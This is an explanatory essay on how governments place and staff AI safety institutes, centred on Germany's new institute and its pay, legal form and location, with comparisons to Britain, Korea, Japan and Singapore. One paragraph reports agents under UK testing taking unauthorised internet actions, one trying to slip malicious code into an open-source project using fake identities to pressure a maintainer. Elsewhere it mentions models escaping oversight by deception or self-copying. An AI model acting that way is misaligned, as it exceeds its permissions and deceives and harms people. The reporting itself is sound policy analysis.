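# Where AI safety bodies should sit, and whether they should include medicine and social science

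## What AI safety bodies do and where they have been placed

An AI safety body is an organisation whose main job is to test AI systems for danger or to research how to make them safe. Universities and charities run some of these bodies, but the best-known ones belong to governments and are usually called AI safety institutes (AISIs), though some have replaced "safety" with "security" in their names. AISIs test models, do research and advise ministers, and most have no power to regulate. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists eleven, including the European Union's, that Germany could study as it builds its own.

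Most of these institutes are legally part of an older organisation, called the host institution, which supplies their employment rules, budget line, premises and reputation. For example, an institute inside a cybersecurity agency will normally pay its staff on the agency's scales, and a company that lends it an unreleased model has to consider what else the agency does.

A body also has a mandate, the list of risks and tasks a government officially asks it to cover. Host and mandate can change separately. In 2025 the United States renamed its institute and gave it a mission weighted towards national security, innovation and competitiveness, but kept it in the same standards laboratory.

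### Testing, research, guidance and advice

*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sorted the institutes' work into research, testing and guidance. Research covers foundational technical questions, such as why a model behaves as it does and whether it stays reliable under attack. For testing, the institutes work with companies to examine models, ideally before release. Guidance is written advice to companies and public bodies on how to build, test and manage AI systems. CSIS considered it unusual for one government body to do all three, and attributed this to the speed of AI development and the number of open research questions. Elizabeth Kelly, who then directed the US institute, argued that the three reinforce one another, presumably because experience of testing models helps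 people write better guidance on it.

A fourth task is advising government, and in Germany it may become the main one. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, describe proposals for the German institute to regularly assess AI risks for all the federal ministries together, in addition to its technical tests. The international statement that Germany signed in 2024 was less demanding. Its wording, "research, testing, and/or developing guidance", allowed for a body that does only one of these things.

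Most AI safety bodies do not regulate. The European Union's AI Office is an exception because it can use legal powers under the EU's AI Act, while the UK institute has no regulatory powers (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). It does not certify products either, and according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, its evaluations are not meant to declare any system safe.

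A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The institutes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In July 2026 a group of them completed a joint guide to good practice, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines its contents. Evaluators first decide what they want to find out and choose suitable benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They record the settings the model runs under and the criteria for scoring its answers, because laboratories cannot compare results without them. They then try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. A model that fails a hacking task on a bare prompt may pass with the right tools and a few more attempts. Evaluators also keep logs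 and check for bugs, because a broken test can make a capable model appear incapable.

Some evaluations run automatically over thousands of questions. In others, called red-teaming, experts try to get the model to produce harmful output. Tests of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with some autonomy, are harder to contain. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at the UK institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project, using fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. Wählisch notes that the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored what it did. The institute found and disclosed the incident itself.

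A human-participant study is an experiment or survey that measures what people do, believe or suffer when they use an AI system. If a government worries that a chatbot could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, evaluators can run a model evaluation, in which they ask the model laboratory questions and mark its answers. They can also run an uplift study, a human-participant study that measures how much the AI adds to what people can do. For this, they would recruit amateurs, give half of them the chatbot and the other half an ordinary search engine, and see which group gets further. Kore and Dhawan count uplift tests as one kind of evaluation, which is reasonable because both methods address the same worry. But an uplift study also needs volunteers, their informed consent and usually an ethics review, and it cannot be completed overnight by computers alone.

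Singapore's institute recommends combining automatic scoring with human evaluation, in which people judge a system's outputs. Nobody measures how the system affects these people, so their work is not a human-participant study.

### From Bletchley to an international network

The state institutes began in Britain. In April 2023 the UK government created a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, secured promises from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let government testers examine their models before release. Mohanty and Bharadwaj write that until then companies had normally just briefed officials on the risks. In November 2023 Sunak's government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where participating companies committed to independent testing of their latest models. Britain turned its taskforce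 into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute the same month. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in the first half of 2024.

The second summit met in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes based on that statement. Germany and Italy signed but did not become founding members of the network, while Kenya became a founding member without having signed. The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024.

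The word "safety" then fell out of favour. Kore and Dhawan write that safety was reduced to a side event at the Paris summit of February 2025, and Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute the same month. The network dropped the word from its own name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name accurately describes the members' joint work, which is mostly comparing testing methods.

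In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute listed the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. These are the same ten members as in 2024. India has an institute but is not on the list. Germany is not on it either, but the German institute had not officially opened when the list appeared. Pralle and colleagues read Germany's joint statements with Britain and France as a sign that it means to join.

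### Nine kinds of host

The Seoul statement did not specify where governments should put their institutes, and governments mostly used existing organisations. The table gives one example of each kind of host, in order of starting date.

| Kind of host | Body | Host institution | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 |
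| Standards laboratory | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | November 2023 |
| Information-technology agency | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 |
| Technical university | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | May 2024 |
| Electronics research institute | South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 |
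| Research council and research charity | Canadian AI Safety Institute | National Research Council and the charity CIFAR, under the industry ministry | November 2024 |
| Federation of agencies | France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Four existing public organisations | January 2025 |
| Partner network | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Universities and other partners, under the IT ministry | January 2025 |
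| Cybersecurity and network regulators | German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) | Federal Office for Information Security and Federal Network Agency | August 2026 |

The starting dates mark different events. The American date is that of an announcement. Singapore's is the month the government gave an existing university centre an additional title, and Germany's is the official opening, twelve weeks after the National Security Council decided to create the institute. A small German team was reportedly at work by early August.

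"Ministry" in the first row means that the institute sits inside a government department, with no agency in between. The other bodies also answer to ministers, but indirectly. NIST, for example, belongs to the US Department of Commerce. A body's host is therefore a separate matter from the minister responsible for it, as the German case clearly shows. *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (Invest in Berlin, 2026) reports that the ministries for digital affairs and the interior set up the institute jointly. Its first staff and expertise come from the Federal Office for Information Security, which covers "security", and the Federal Network Agency, which covers "safety". The industry association Bitkom (2026) had wanted a simpler arrangement, with the institute attached to the digital ministry under one clearly responsible lead, so that it could decide quickly.

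For some rows it is hard to name a single host. France's INESIA brings together four organisations that already worked on cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. France created no new legal entity for it, and each organisation still employs its own staff. Canada and India also spread the work across several institutions.

Germany's two hosts are also unusual in having enforcement powers of their own. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026) describes itself as the central coordinator of AI Act supervision in Germany and the market surveillance authority for products that no federal body had regulated before. The institute itself has no regulatory role, and Pralle and colleagues expect this combination to be awkward. The arrangement may not last, since the government has not yet settled the institute's permanent legal form.

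None of the nine hosts is a health ministry, a medical research agency or a social-science institute. Some can draw on colleagues in those fields, for instance at Nanyang Technological University or through CIFAR, which funds research across many disciplines. But the hosts mainly work in engineering, computing and measurement, probably because governments wanted to test models soon and turned to organisations that already employed engineers. CSIS found that the early institutes prioritised technical hires and opened offices in cities with many AI specialists, such as San Francisco.

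### Host and staff mix

An institute with a technical host need not have a purely technical staff. NIST, a measurement laboratory known for its physicists and engineers, has also employed cognitive psychologists for years, some of whom study why office workers click on phishing emails. They work in a different part of NIST from the AI centre, so they are not evidence about the centre's own team, but they show that a standards laboratory can recruit behavioural scientists and find them useful work.

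The US institute also brought in questions about people through a consortium it set up with more than 200 companies, universities and civil-society groups. One of the nine tasks it offered them was to study "how humans make sense of and engage with AI in different contexts". The members' researchers do not work for the institute, and an institute that relies on outside partners for its social science may have no staff who can judge the quality of that work.

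The UK institute sits within an ordinary government department, which has proved capable of hosting a technical team. Kore and Dhawan report that the institute had assembled more than 30 technical researchers by about its first anniversary.

Across the institutes, Kore and Dhawan found leadership teams weighted heavily towards computer science, possibly at the expense of social science and ethics. They give no headcount, so this is an informed impression more than a measurement. They attribute the imbalance to the institutes' technical focus, which is a matter of mandate, and do not mention host organisations. If they are right, moving an institute from a standards laboratory to a university would change little unless the government also changed the institute's mandate.

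Some people at technical institutions want a broad mandate. In the German debate, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, a computer-science institute, argued that the AI safety institute should cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment and healthcare. Bitkom wanted it to cover only threats from frontier models.

A government has to decide where to put an AI safety body and whom to employ in it. Choosing a technical agency as the host does not settle what kinds of staff the body needs, but the host's rules do limit the contract terms the body can offer, whether to a psychologist or a machine-learning engineer.

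## How the host limits pay, legal form and recruitment

An AI safety body normally takes over its host's employment rules, so a government that chooses a host also chooses the body's employment terms, sometimes without much discussion. There has been plenty of discussion in Germany because the government opened its institute before settling the legal form.

### From legal form to staff

A body's legal form determines who employs its staff. A German ministry or federal agency employs people either as civil servants, whose pay parliament sets by law, or as public employees under a collective agreement. The agreement grades posts by their duties and required qualifications, and employees move up steps within a grade as they gain experience. A unit head who wants to hire a particular machine-learning engineer therefore cannot simply match a competing offer. A company, even one wholly owned by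 the state, has more room to negotiate, although conditions attached to public money can remove it.

Recruitment is often slow as well. Public employers normally advertise each post, compare applicants formally and consult staff representatives before making an offer, and good candidates may take other jobs in the meantime. A government can speed this up. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) credits unbureaucratic structures and competitive pay with helping the UK institute assemble a team of leading researchers and company experts in its first eleven weeks. The then prime minister personally helped recruit the first of them, which is support few agencies can count on.

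Security clearance adds another delay, because staff who read classified threat assessments need vetting, which usually takes longer for people who have lived in several countries. Bitkom wants the German institute to hire top technical talent internationally and, in the medium term, to gain access to classified material. These aims partly conflict. The institute could clear only some of its staff, but the others could not see some of the evidence behind its advice.

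Secondment avoids most of these delays. An agency lends an employee, who keeps the same pay and the right to return, and nobody has to advertise a post. But an agency can lend only the kinds of people it already has. A cybersecurity agency can lend people who know how to break into a network, but probably nobody who has run a clinical trial.

Opportunities for promotion affect whether people stay. In many agencies promotion means moving to a higher-graded post, which often involves managing others, so a researcher who wants to keep running experiments may soon have no higher post to apply for. Research institutes are more likely to have senior posts for people who mainly do research.

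Bitkom's paper expects the institute's mission, agility and technical excellence to attract staff more than pay does. It recommends hiring a technical head of international standing first, because good researchers want to work with other good researchers. It still insists that the institute must be able to pay above the public-sector pay scale.

### Germany's start inside two agencies

Germany's National Security Council decided to create the institute on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the government had signed the Seoul statement. The immediate trigger was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Wählisch writes that the issue gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use the model against Germany's financial system. *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, a post from the trustworthy AI research centre CERTAIN, reports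 that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the model's release.

The council's decision was mainly about cybersecurity. The Decoder, an online magazine about AI, said the goal was to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) added that the institute was to examine laws for crises and promote exchange with other countries. People still disagree about how far the mandate should extend beyond such tasks.

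The government began with what it called a virtual institution, a nucleus that draws on existing capacity at the two host agencies. This allowed a quick start because it needed no new employer and apparently no new law. About eight weeks after the decision, a ministry spokesperson reported that the nucleus was working. But staff at the two federal agencies presumably work on federal terms, and Pralle and colleagues doubt that ordinary public-sector pay can attract the "top expertise from world-class experts" that the digital minister had promised.

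In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure. On 27 October, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, and intended to build it up step by step.

### The contest over location

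Politicians took an interest in the institute's location, while its legal form interested mostly specialists. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were the main contenders. n-tv's *Mehring fordert* (2026) reported on 21 August that Bavaria's digital minister considered Munich the right place, and the city's supporters pointed to its technology companies and research community. Darmstadt had engineering and cybersecurity expertise, and Berlin had the federal ministries. Individual members of parliament also backed Dresden. A site in Bonn would have put the institute next to the headquarters of the Federal Office for Information Security.

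Saarbrücken's bid was the most elaborate. The city has a university, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the CISPA centre for information security, two Max Planck Institutes and branch offices of both host agencies. Several research institutions signed a letter of support. The state's minister-president offered money, possibly including the institute's rent for a time, and the opposition Christian Democrats in the state parliament also backed the bid. Supporters presented it as part of the region's transition to a technology economy, which is a reasonable aim of regional policy but has little to do with how well the institute would work.

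Berlin was chosen for at least the first phase, and the institute started there on 31 August 2026 (dpa-AFX, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, 2026). Reports said the aim was to be close to the federal government's work. Pralle and colleagues think this is the right criterion for a body that will brief several ministries, sometimes at short notice and sometimes on classified matters. They compare it with the foreign intelligence service, whose headquarters the government moved from Pullach in Bavaria to Berlin for similar reasons. They add that Berlin has one of the country's largest clusters of AI companies and a branch of DFKI, and that its status as the capital may make recruiting easier there than in the other possible locations.

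The government has not said where the second phase will take place. Saarland's economy minister would have preferred a single decision for the whole institute and said the state would try again. This uncertainty could make recruitment harder, because an experienced researcher with a family may hesitate to move to Berlin for an institute that might later expand in Saarbrücken.

### The proposal for a federally owned company

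Pralle and colleagues suggest turning the institute into a GmbH, a German limited liability company, with the federal government as its only owner. German lawyers call this formal privatisation, which means that the state keeps the task and only the organisation that carries it out changes. The model is SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, a state-owned GmbH that funds high-risk innovation projects and has had its own statute, the SPRIND Act, since 2023.

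A company under private law is not bound by public-sector collective agreements in the same way as a federal authority, so it can write its own contracts. But Germany's *Besserstellungsverbot*, a ban on better treatment, prevents bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. A GmbH funded by the federal government would normally fall under this ban, so becoming a company would do little by itself to raise pay. SPRIND can avoid the ban because section 5 of its Act lets it decide for itself to pay more where compelling reasons require it. Parliament reasoned that employers in highly competitive fields have to negotiate quickly and make binding offers. If SPRIND had to ask a ministry about each salary, it would lose candidates while it waited.

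A second advantage is a more flexible budget. Federal money normally comes in annual portions, which suits a body whose plans change slowly, but AI evaluation priorities can change within months. Section 15(2) of the Federal Budget Code allows parliament to designate funds for "self-administration", so the recipient can carry them into later years and move them between approved purposes. The SPRIND Act applies this to 30 per cent of the company's annual federal allocation. For an institute with €75 million a year, the same share would be €22.5 million, enough to reserve some for evaluating a model that nobody expected when the budget was drawn up.

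Other groups want much the same arrangement. Bitkom calls for a federally owned GmbH with an exemption from the pay ban. Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the German AI-risk think tank's entry in the parliamentary lobby register, calls for the same and names SPRIND as the model. This agreement shows support for the idea but is weak evidence that it would work, since all three cite the UK institute as the example to follow, and it is not a company. The UK institute sits inside a ministry and still pays more competitively than the rest of the civil service, so a government can evidently loosen pay rules without changing the legal form. Pralle and colleagues accept that comparable terms might be possible under German public law and call this an open question.

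The GmbH would have the desired freedoms only if parliament passed a law granting them. Bitkom proposes that the cabinet found the company quickly and that legislation supply the exemption, so the company could have to pay staff at federal rates until the law takes effect. SPRIND is an imperfect precedent because it funds other people's projects, whereas the institute would need a large technical staff of its own and would handle unreleased models and possibly state secrets.

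Secondments to a private company could be more complicated because it cannot appoint civil servants. Officials from the two host agencies, and most German professors, would need a formal assignment or a period of leave to work there. Higher pay might also cause resentment. If the institute paid its security testers much more than the Federal Office for Information Security pays people with similar skills, it would probably recruit many of them from that office, moving scarce staff from one public body to another.

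Public control is the most debatable point. Pralle and colleagues argue that company law preserves accountability, because the government, as sole shareholder, would appoint the executive director, could issue instructions and would have comprehensive rights to information. But these powers would belong to the government, not to parliament or the public, and members of parliament would mostly have to question the company indirectly, through the responsible ministry. The articles of association could reduce the problem by requiring published accounts and regular reports to parliament. In principle, limited liability would cap what the federal budget could lose if a test damaged somebody else's systems, but it might also leave the owner of those systems without full compensation.

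On balance, the case for the pay exemption and the flexible budget is stronger than the case for the company's legal form. The GmbH is attractive mainly because parliament has already written a statute for one, and lawyers can copy that statute faster than they can draft a new exception within public law.

### Public pay, the UK institute and AI companies

German federal employees with a master's degree or doctorate usually start in grade 13 of the collective agreement, and the ordinary scale ends at grade 15. In 2026 these grades pay roughly €60,000 to €100,000 a year, depending on experience. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical posts with total packages of about £65,000 to £145,000, or roughly €75,000 to €165,000. A large part of each package was an allowance for technical talent, paid on top of an ordinary civil-service salary. That year, leading AI companies commonly advertised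 research and engineering posts in the United States at base salaries above $300,000, plus shares.

These figures are rough and the posts do not match exactly, but the gaps are large enough that some error would not close them. The UK institute pays its most senior technical staff far more than the top of the German scale, and far less than an AI company would. The gap with company pay has probably widened since then. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry report by the payroll platform Rise, according to which compensation for AI safety and alignment specialists has risen 45 per cent since 2023.

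Even complete freedom over pay would not let a public institute match the companies. According to Bitkom, the UK institute has a budget of about €76 million and more than 250 staff, which leaves at most about €300,000 per person for salaries, premises, equipment and everything else. The German proposals, which range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, would provide a similar amount per person if the institute were of similar size. For the first two years, Bitkom proposes a lower minimum of €100 million across both years, and it wants the government to release the money in stages as the institute succeeds in hiring top people.

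The UK institute has nevertheless recruited well, which supports Bitkom's view that mission and colleagues matter more than money. But it seems a public body must still pay enough that people can afford the drop in salary, and the German scale may be too low for engineers with offers from AI companies. A recent doctoral graduate might accept €65,000 for a few years of unusual work, but someone with a mortgage and a company salary several times higher probably would not.

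### Doctors and social scientists

Most of the German argument about pay concerns technical experts. The same pay scale would be less of an obstacle to hiring psychologists or doctors, who have different job options.

For many social scientists, the main alternative to a federal job is a university. German universities pay researchers with doctorates on a public scale close to the federal one, and many of these posts are temporary. A permanent federal job in grade 13 or 14 would be attractive to a sociologist on her third fixed-term contract, without an exemption from the pay ban. Economists, statisticians and some psychologists are exceptions, because technology companies hire them too.

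A specialist doctor who left a German hospital for an institute bound by the federal pay scale would usually take a pay cut, though a smaller one than an engineer from an AI company. Hospitals pay doctors under separate collective agreements, and specialists usually earn more there than on the general public scale, particularly with night and weekend duty. The exemption in the SPRIND Act might be harder to use for doctors. Its wording about compelling reasons could cover them, but parliament had in mind fast negotiations in highly competitive fields, and an institute would have to argue that psychiatry, for example, is such a field.

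The larger obstacle for a doctor is time away from patients. Work at an AI institute may not count towards the qualification of a doctor still training as a specialist, and a fully trained surgeon loses skill without regular practice. An institute that wants practising doctors would do better to offer half-time posts and let them spend the other half of their time in a hospital. Location matters for such posts, but the contest between the cities largely ignored this. Neither Wählisch nor Pralle and colleagues include a hospital among the attractions they list for each city. Berlin has the Charité, one of Europe's largest university hospitals, so a doctor there could do both jobs in the same city.

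Most professors hold their posts for life, and few would give one up for a new institute whose legal form and funding the government has not settled. The usual solution in Germany is a joint appointment, in which a professor keeps the university chair and also works at a research centre. DFKI and CISPA are limited companies (GmbHs) and have leading scientists who hold university chairs, so a GmbH can make joint appointments even though it cannot appoint civil servants. A security agency can also sign agreements with universities, but it probably has less experience doing so.

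Joint appointments would also suit the people already working on the subject. CERTAIN describes a detailed concept for a German institute by seven researchers, all attached to universities or research centres (DFKI, CISPA, the Oxford Internet Institute and the University of Freiburg). One of them, Kevin Baum, warned against adding to fragmentation by simply building another centre, which is another reason to share staff instead of competing for them.

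Among researchers, academics who plan to return to a university depend most on being free to publish, because appointment committees judge candidates largely by their publications and cannot read confidential briefings. After three years of writing such briefings, an engineer can still find a job at an AI company, which will test her skills directly, but a sociologist may have trouble getting a professorship. An institute cannot promise to publish everything, since companies will lend it unreleased models in confidence and some results could help attackers. It could, however, agree with researchers in advance which parts of a project they may publish and how long a review may take.

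Bitkom praises the UK institute's papers at leading AI conferences and its study in *Science*, and argues that such research is necessary to attract top talent. Wählisch wants the German institute to be free to publish inconvenient findings, as protection against political pressure. That freedom would also help it recruit academics, who may value it more than a higher salary. Yet the legal changes Bitkom and Kira request are an exemption from the pay ban and later access to classified material. Neither asks for joint appointments, part-time clinical work or a right to publish, although the government could include all of these in the same statute.

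## How a technical host shapes what gets studied

An AI safety body takes on its host's research methods as well as its pay scales, because many of its first staff come from the host or similar organisations and bring the methods they know. Suppose a minister asks whether companion chatbots harm lonely teenagers. Engineers at an electronics institute can write 500 messages from imaginary teenagers, send them to ten chatbots and score the replies within a week or two. Following 500 real teenagers for a year would answer the question better, but the engineers may never have run such a study, and their institute may have no ethics committee to approve one.

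The host's clients also influence what gets studied. People at an agency that serves technology companies spend much of their time with those companies and learn what worries them, but seldom meet patients or teachers. Hosts also reward different work. Staff at a standards laboratory get credit for standards that others adopt, academics for papers, and officials at a technology-promotion agency for tools that companies use.

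If these influences are strong, a body's published work should resemble its host's. South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Britain have each put a body inside a technical host, which allows a rough check. The check is rough because there are only four cases, and because each government presumably knew its host's strengths when choosing it.

### South Korea's electronics institute

South Korea's institute is hosted by the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). Its legal basis is Article 12 of the country's AI Basic Act, which makes the science minister responsible for protecting people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks (quoted in a presentation by Korea AISI, 2025). That wording could cover a chatbot that worsens an eating disorder as well as one that helps somebody make nerve gas.

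The institute's own priorities are narrower. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* gives two examples of risks that need national management: models that could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. It takes both from "global discussions", so neither is an ETRI speciality.

Korea AISI's research follows these priorities closely. In January 2026 the US State Department convened a four-day exchange at the institute on AI and weapons of mass destruction, with visits to ETRI and South Korea's defence research agency. Korea AISI reported presenting tests of agents in sandboxes (closed computer environments), software that automatically writes weapons-related test prompts, and a platform for running benchmarks and red-teaming at scale. It also discussed detecting deepfakes and jailbreaks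 (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Its account listed "uplift" as well, but described it as amplified model performance and did not mention tests with volunteers.

Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, all of them after release. The science ministry said that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models, and that the institute had done so for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* reported that the institute used its own evaluation tools for that test, whose results appeared in December 2025. The lack of testing before release is probably not the host's fault, because Money Today found that South Korea had no legal or institutional channel through which companies could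 submit unreleased models.

ETRI's own work is similar. Its researchers built HoliSafe-Bench, a safety benchmark for models that handle both images and text, and ETRI released six safer models alongside it. ETRI also edits an international standard for red-teaming. But Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness* reports that ETRI is also working with Asan Medical Center, a large Seoul hospital, on red-teaming methods for digital medical products. That work brings ETRI closer to medicine than the safety institute's list of priorities would suggest.

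Korea AISI also publishes on politics, and its third quarterly forecast, announced in *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026), applies a data science method to a social subject. Staff extracted keywords from three months of news and calculated how central each was to the network of words that appeared together. "Regulation" came first on two of the measures. Experts then wrote three scenarios for AI policy, industry and geopolitics. The institute takes the result as a sign that AI safety is moving from voluntary promises to formal governance, but word counts can't establish that, because they mainly show what journalists were writing about. A political scientist might have interviewed regulators or compared draft laws.

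### Japan's agency for the technology industry

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which hosts Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), works on cybersecurity and digital skills and has close ties to industry. The institute's formal remit is broad. Its annual report, *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), defines AI safety to include fairness, privacy and transparency, and counts psychological and economic harm among the risks. The Cabinet Office and other ministries set the policy and instruct the institute, which develops criteria and methods. The health ministry is one of twelve ministries and agencies in this arrangement, but the five research partners, including IPA, work mainly in computing, engineering and natural science.

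In March 2026 the institute had about 30 full-time and part-time staff in six teams, for strategy, frameworks, technology, security, standards and the use of AI. None is a medical or social-science team, though individual members may have such training. The annual report says that the institute must work with others on problems technology alone cannot solve, and that public-sector employment terms make recruitment hard, as they do in Germany.

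Much of what the institute produces is for companies. In September 2025 it released a free, open-source tool for evaluating AI systems, then asked roughly ten AI businesses how to improve it. Their task force's report, Japan AISI's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版）* (2026), warns against unsafe AI that harms users and the developer's reputation, and against AI so safe and inconvenient that nobody wants it. The second concern is fair, and developers are likely to raise it. A group of patients or consumers would probably have started with a different question, perhaps how to complain when a system gives bad advice.

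Japan AISI's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) looks like clear evidence that a technical host can produce more than technical work. It covers products such as health-advice chatbots, mental-health apps and software that drafts medical records. It advises small companies to find medical expertise, from outside advisers if necessary. It also includes an account by Awarefy, a mental-health app maker whose psychologists help set rules for the app's character and write risky test messages. Awarefy admits to an unsolved problem. When the app suggests professional help, some users answer that they are asking an AI because they cannot get help anywhere else.

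Most of the guide's writers came from companies. Ubie, a health-technology firm, led the group, whose members included Awarefy, the food company Ajinomoto and an AI-testing firm. No hospital, medical society or patient organisation was a member. The guide excludes AI that counts as a medical device, because a law already governs its approval, and it covers only text-based models. It can help developers check a product before launch, but it does not measure what happened to users.

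This division of labour is deliberate. Japan AISI describes a system in which experts from the relevant fields, mainly in private companies, run trials and write the guides for each sector. Its *事業実証WGの成果について* (2026) names a national industrial research institute as leader of the robotics group and IPA as leader of the data quality group. Japan AISI itself leads only the group on conformity assessment, the procedures for checking whether a product meets a standard.

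Other Japanese work goes further into social questions. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) describes a set of Japanese safety benchmarks that the institute is building through eight subgroups. Four subgroups deal with jailbreaks, information leaks, agents and security. The others cover bias, misinformation, harm from conversations with AI, and risks specific to particular fields. In October 2026 the institute also added education and geographic AI to its priority sectors. Its list of risks for schools includes emotional dependence and "metacognitive laziness", in which pupils stop monitoring their own thinking.

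Since 2024 the institute has also surveyed how well suppliers explain AI systems to their users. IPA publishes the survey, a simple human-participant study that an agency experienced in sending questionnaires to businesses could run without new skills. It covers explanations and reliability, but not users' health.

### Singapore's university centre

Before it became Singapore's AI safety institute, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University had a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars for research on "trust technologies", meaning methods that protect data or make digital systems more reliable. The centre's *Our Publications* lists 2026 papers that reflect this background, including ones on biometric login and on an encryption method for finding wireless services.

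According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, one of its two main areas of testing is whether AI works safely and fairly across languages and cultures. It has worked with Japan's institute to translate safety benchmarks, and with Canada's to check whether AI models that mark other models' answers do so consistently in different languages. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a non-profit, Humane Intelligence, ran a challenge in which more than 350 people from nine countries looked for stereotypes in four models. The participants worked in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI.

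The international network has also done joint work of this kind. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety* dates the announcement of one multilingual exercise to February 2025, and the participating institutes published detailed results that summer. Such a test suits a technical team, which can translate a set of prompts, run them through a model and compare the scores. It still needs people who know the culture, because a literal translation can turn a veiled insult into a harmless remark, and the model can then pass without being tested on the insult. The scores also cover only the model's answers, so researchers would have to study speakers of Malay or Korean to find out whether those answers change what they believe.

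Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data while doing office work. Singapore AISI (2026) describes 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, and five kinds of leakage risk. In one, an agent fails to recognise that information such as a password is sensitive. In another, it treats an outsider like a colleague. The main finding was that an agent can complete a task correctly and still mishandle data. The institutes also found that human and automated markers could disagree because people have different opinions about a task and its context. Whether it is acceptable to mention a colleague's sick leave depends on who is asking and why, so the engineers had to deal with social norms in an ordinary security test.

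Singapore AISI also lists "societal impact studies" as an area of work and mentions emotional dependency and cognitive offloading (leaving thinking or remembering to a machine). *About Us* describes several completed technical tests but no completed study on these subjects, so for now the listing is better evidence of what the institute plans to do than of what it has done. The institute is well placed to do these studies because Nanyang has psychologists and a medical school, and a computer scientist there can propose a joint project without a contract between two agencies. Weapons risks, which are prominent in South Korea, are not among Singapore's main testing areas.

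### Britain's measurement laboratory

The UK Centre for AI Measurement is separate from the UK institute and belongs to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards. It officially launched on 10 November 2026. The government's contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), lists £10.5 million in funding before tax for the four years to March 2030. The centre must speed up the creation of AI testing tools, research good evaluation practice with a focus on highly capable systems, help companies develop AI assurance products (services that check whether a system is trustworthy) and share knowledge.

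None of these tasks is tied to a specific risk. A body that improves measurement in general could help with tests of hacking, medical advice or bias, but its contract does not require it to examine any of them. What it studies will depend largely on who asks for help, and the contract mentions industry and the assurance sector but not hospitals or schools.

The staff have more varied backgrounds than the host's name suggests. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* shows that the centre's head, Stacie Hoffmann, studied communication and media governance and previously led the government's work on digital standards. NPL's head of science for AI is also a professor of systems and synthetic biology, and another leading scientist specialises in data quality and uncertainty. The launch programme was more uniform. NPL scientists gave two short talks on measurement protocols, and the panels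 included people from assurance companies, a trade association and the UK institute. Two panellists had trained in philosophy, but none of the panel members was a practising doctor.

It is too early to judge the centre by its publications, but NPL's tests of facial recognition for the police give some idea of what it could do. They report how performance varies between demographic groups. Fairness is a social question, and careful measurement helps to answer part of it. If a system misidentifies one group twice as often as another, the police and their critics can at least argue from the same figure, though measurement can't settle whether police should scan a crowd at all.

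### The strengths of a technical host

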